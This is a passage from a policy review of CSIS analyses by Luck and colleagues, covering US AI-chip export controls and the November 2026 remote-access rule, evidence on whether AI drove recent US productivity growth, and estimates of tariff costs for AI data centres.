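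Luck's criticism of the 2023 and 2024 additions as excessive is consistent with his complaint that there were none for eight months, because in both cases he objects to trade policy deciding a security question. A government makes the same mistake whether it adds a control to gain leverage in trade talks or withholds a justified listing to protect a trade truce. The essay notes that controls that might affect China effectively stopped after the October truce, and it counts this as a loss. The survey is also compatible with this view, since a company can get a quick and predictable answer even if the answer is no.

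Luck and his co-authors don't provide a test for telling a justified listing from an excessive one. Defence officials under Biden designated CXMT a Chinese military company, but it is also a large commercial producer of memory chips. Someone who agreed with the whole essay could still argue for or against listing CXMT.

### AI chips and the case for stricter controls

Luck does not seem to have published a position of his own on which AI chips the United States should sell to China. The essay supports "targeted controls" that protect military advantages, and it objects to the H20 sales as part of a trade bargain. It does not argue, as supporters of stricter controls usually do, that the chip itself was too powerful to sell.

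Allen says the best Chinese AI companies report that H20s would help them. He also thinks Huawei would be a much greater threat to Nvidia today if the United States had never restricted it. On this view, the controls have protected American companies from a competitor, even if they have cost those companies sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the disagreement in Washington. Some people want to lift the controls on advanced chips so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese customers stay dependent on them. Others reply that sales would fill a gap in China's chip supply, and that China would pursue self-reliance anyway.

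Much of the disagreement is about timing. If Chinese AI developers can't find a good substitute for Nvidia's chips now, a ban slows them down immediately, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and a reason to catch up. Stricter controls make sense to those who think the next few years of AI development matter most. The survey can't settle this, because it covered many kinds of goods and relied on companies' own answers. In it, 88% of respondents said they had foreign competitors with comparable products, but companies that want licences have a reason to say buyers can go elsewhere.

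In January 2026 BIS loosened export controls by starting to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, if exporters met certain conditions. In November the administration tightened the rules on renting chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent time on the same chip in another country, such as Malaysia. US policy had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited this access slightly, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The House of Representatives has twice passed bills on remote access. The first stalled in the Senate, and the second faces opposition from industry and foreign governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

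BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the parent company is based there. Because the rule depends on who uses the chips, it also covers a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

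According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed and precision. The January rule on sales to China covers chips rated below 21,000, so passing the threshold would take at least about 570 of them. Small rentals are therefore not subject to the new requirement, but linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to avoid the requirement by splitting up a large order.

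The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule's purpose is proper by the standard of the arms-race essay, because it applies an existing security control to a route around it. The rule also ends the standstill that the essay describes. Its method is further from what Luck and his co-authors recommend, because Washington acted alone and threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the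 Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS still has to process the applications, though, and these will now include sales to five more countries. Most of the firms that Koren and Luck surveyed were already waiting more than six months.

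## Analysis of AI's effect on the US economy

The fight over AI chips rests largely on the belief that AI will make the countries that lead in it richer and stronger. In July 2026 Luck asked whether AI had made the United States more productive. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck argues that this pattern looks more like the end of a period of labour hoarding than the early payoff from new technology that optimists see. In his account, firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return, and later reduced the surplus.

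### How productivity can rise without new technology

Suppose a bakery needs 100 people to fill its orders but employs 110, each working 40 hours a week. If it bakes 44,000 loaves a week, it produces 10 loaves per hour worked. If it lets the ten spare people go and still bakes 44,000 loaves, it produces 11 per hour. Productivity has risen 10%, though the bakery's ovens and methods haven't changed. The gain happens only once, because the bakery has no more spare workers to let go. If the national figures reflect many businesses doing the same, productivity growth should eventually fall back toward its old rate.

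### Luck's four tests

Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. Compared with 2013–2019, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025, while output growth barely changed. The acceleration in productivity therefore came from slower growth in labour input. Growth in capital (equipment, buildings and software) slowed too. Luck finds that hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology, unless the statistics badly undercount intangible capital.

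These totals fit Luck's explanation, but they would also fit a technology that let firms produce the same amount with fewer people. Luck concedes this, then makes a stronger claim about multifactor productivity, which is output growth minus the contributions of labour and capital growth. He calculates that slower labour growth accounts for slightly more than the entire pickup in this measure, which leaves technology with a slightly negative contribution. This reasoning holds only if the missing hours had been more or less idle. Otherwise, producing the same output with less labour is a gain in productivity. The national totals can't show whether the hours were idle, so the claim depends on the industry evidence that comes later.

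Luck's second test uses a productivity series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard firms work their existing employees and equipment. A factory running below capacity becomes more productive when orders increase, even without new technology, and the adjustment tries to remove that effect. Over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, the adjusted measure grew by only 0.07%, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

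The gap between those two numbers is only partly cyclical. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* explains that the bank's measure also adjusts for how much equipment and technology workers have. If a company buys AI servers and its staff produce more as a result, the measure excludes some or all of the gain because it counts as a return on the servers. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* attributes the recent growth in output per hour to investment as well as more intensive use of workers and machines. The 0.07% figure also covers only one year and comes from a quarterly series that, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, omits some corrections because the data are unavailable. It is a good reason to doubt that a boom has begun, but a weaker reason to think AI has contributed nothing.

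Luck thinks today's figures resemble those of 2009. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity jumped because firms cut labour faster than output. During the internet boom, output accelerated along with productivity, to about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3%. Luck also considers whether the early years of the personal computer, before its benefits appeared in national statistics, are a better comparison. From 1987 to 1995 output grew by about 3% a year and productivity by about 1.5%, but hours worked were rising, and Luck writes that today they are falling.

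That last claim seems too strong. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour input, which combines hours with changes in the make-up of the workforce, grew by 1.1% in 2025. Hours rose in 33 states that year, according to the bureau's *Productivity* page. Hours have been growing more slowly, but probably not shrinking, so the difference from the early computer years is one of degree. The 1990s are also easier to interpret now than they were then, because, as the San Francisco Fed points out, economists recognised that decade's surge only once it was well under way.

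The last test compares industries, because those most exposed to AI should show the largest gains if AI were behind the acceleration. Luck tried six measures of exposure, including one built from Anthropic's data on about two million conversations with its Claude models. None of them predicted which industries' hours growth slowed most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated through 2024. Labour hoarding did predict the slowdown in hours. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 slowed the most afterwards. This relationship was statistically significant and remained strong when Luck included each AI measure in the same regression, while none of the AI measures predicted anything.

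This is his best evidence, because the AI and hoarding explanations imply changes in different industries. But an industry with an unusually large workforce in 2021 would tend to grow more slowly afterwards for many reasons, and errors in the 2021 figures could produce the same pattern. The test also explains differences between industries, not the national total, so it would miss any productivity gain from AI that was equal across industries.

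Luck cautions that the null result rules out only effects large enough to affect whole industries by 2024, the last year with published industry-level data when he wrote. It does not rule out gains inside particular firms. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the result is a poor guide to 2026.

### The budget arithmetic

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumed for the first time that AI would raise future productivity. Faster growth brings in more tax revenue, so deficits would be larger than forecast if the CBO overestimated AI's effect. By the CBO's rule of thumb, a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the total deficit over ten years by about $300 billion.

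Luck estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more if the whole labour-driven part of the acceleration disappeared, and $1.1 trillion more if half of it did. At $300 billion for each 0.1 point of annual growth, the larger figure implies that growth would be about 0.7 points a year lower than expected, or roughly two-thirds of the 1.1-point acceleration since 2022.

The $2.2 trillion is a forecasting error only if the CBO expects all of those 0.7 points to last. Luck doesn't give the size of the CBO's AI adjustment. If it were 0.1 points, being wrong about AI alone would cost about $300 billion. The $2.2 trillion is better read as the cost of treating the whole recent acceleration as permanent.

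Luck recommends that Congress pay for better statistics and cites the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI and require a yearly report on its effects on the labour force. He also warns against using an expected AI boom to excuse policies that slow growth, such as trade barriers and immigration restrictions, both subjects he had studied as an academic.

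### Evidence since July

The strongest opposing evidence came out five weeks after the commentary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) covers 30 service industries in 2025, a year beyond Luck's industry data. Productivity rose by 12.9% at software publishers, whose programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. Output rose by 12.1% and hours fell by 0.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from higher output, as Luck says it should in a technology boom.

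But productivity in software publishing has long grown unusually fast, by an average of 9.7% a year since 1987. The jump in 2025 followed a gain of only 4.0% in 2024, and the average for the two years, about 8.4%, is below the long-run rate. Productivity growth in the other industries doesn't closely match how much AI can help with their work either. Productivity rose by 11.3% in railroads but fell by 0.2% in engineering services, which involve a lot of the office work that AI can help with.

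Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) also reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries while employment in them falls. Either automation or laying off surplus staff would produce both trends. The article cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job losses tend not to occur until a recession. If so, the effect on jobs could come late and all at once, and would be hard to predict from industry data collected during a period of growth.

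The length of the faster growth also makes hoarding less convincing as the main explanation. Firms can release the surplus workers of 2021 only once, so each further year of growth well above 1.3% weakens the case. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* puts the current trend at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a newer figure of 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, so growth has slowed, as Luck would expect, but not by much.

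The Productivity Institute also raises a measurement problem unrelated to AI or hoarding. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau later corrects its job totals against unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and so leave these workers out. If the correction removes their hours while their output stays in the national accounts, measured productivity will be too high.

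Economists at the Federal Reserve Board agree with Luck about AI, though not necessarily about hoarding. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. Together with Luck's results, this is fairly strong evidence that AI did not cause the acceleration that began in 2022, but much weaker evidence about AI's effect over the next few years.

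The analysis could already be rerun with better data. The Kansas City Fed has compared AI adoption with quarterly industry estimates from the Chicago Fed, which are more up to date than the annual figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also published the official 2025 results for major industries in November 2026, in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*. If the AI measures still predict nothing with 2025 included, Luck's case will be much stronger.

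### Tariffs on AI data centres

Companies are spending heavily on the buildings and chips that run AI. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a May 2026 CSIS paper by Evan Brown, Michael Gary, Kate Koren and Luck, estimates how much those costs could rise because of tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds.

Steel, aluminium and copper products face tariffs of 50%, although refined copper is exempt until a review in January 2027. The metal tariffs also cover some finished goods, which raises the price of structural steel, some cooling equipment and certain parts for pumps and transformers. They don't apply to GPU boards (which carry the processors that do most AI computing), server racks or networking equipment, which together make up about 64% of the cost of a data centre. A 25% tariff on certain advanced chips also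 exempts imports for US data centres. The main danger is therefore a future tariff on all chips, which President Trump has proposed setting at 100%.

Brown and colleagues start from a forecast that the United States will invest $2.7 trillion in data centres by 2030. Servers account for about 52% of that cost and storage for 12%. Chips make up as much as 87% of the value of an AI server and about 80% of that of storage, so about 54 cents of every dollar goes on chips, or roughly $1.44 trillion. Brown and colleagues then apply tariffs of 25%, 50% and 100% under different exemptions.

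Some of the published totals don't match the stated import shares. The broadest scenario adds the full $1.44 trillion, as if every chip were imported, although the authors put the imported share at 60%. In the scenario that exempts Taiwan, they say the tariff would apply to 15.8% of chips but raise chip costs by 31.6%, twice that share. They also use a smaller chip total of $1.2 trillion in that scenario. The last column of the table applies the stated shares to $1.44 trillion.

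| 100% tariff on | Published extra cost | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| All imported chips and products containing them | $1.44 trillion | $864 billion |
| Products containing chips, but not chips themselves | About 20% less | About $690 billion |
| All of these, except from Taiwan | $379 billion | About $228 billion |
| All of these, except from firms investing in US manufacturing | Minimal | Minimal |

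The recalculated figures may be too low. The 60% is an average for all chips, and data centres probably import a larger share. In an earlier CSIS commentary, *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, Luck wrote that no US factory made the GPUs that AI servers need. If companies kept to their plans, the broadest tariff would then cost between $864 billion and $1.44 trillion. But companies would probably respond by building less or building abroad, which the estimates don't allow for. In the terms of Luck's academic work, the calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between foreign and American chips at zero. That assumption is reasonable for a few years, since a new US chip factory takes more than three years to go from permits to production.

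The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, paid for the brief, and some of its members would have to pay the tariffs. CCIA separately estimated that a 25% tariff would cost $351 billion over five years. The brief's method gives about $360 billion for a 25% tariff on every chip. The similarity is only weak support for either figure, because both calculations use the same $2.7 trillion forecast and assume that buyers bear the full cost.

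Brown and colleagues recommend exempting chips for US data centres for five years, then phasing in tariffs as American factories reach set levels of output. Companies that used the exemption would have to report each year where they buy their chips and what they invest in US manufacturing. Brown and colleagues also want faster permits for chip factories, more training for technicians, and coordinated exemptions for allies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

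The exemption would prevent most of the extra cost, but until it expired, tariffs would give data-centre companies, some of the largest buyers of advanced chips, no reason to buy American. During those years, the growth of US chipmaking would depend on subsidies and on slower reforms to permits and training. Data centres could also face delays even with cheaper chips. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, buyers wait up to five years for large power transformers, and a data centre can't switch on its chips without one.
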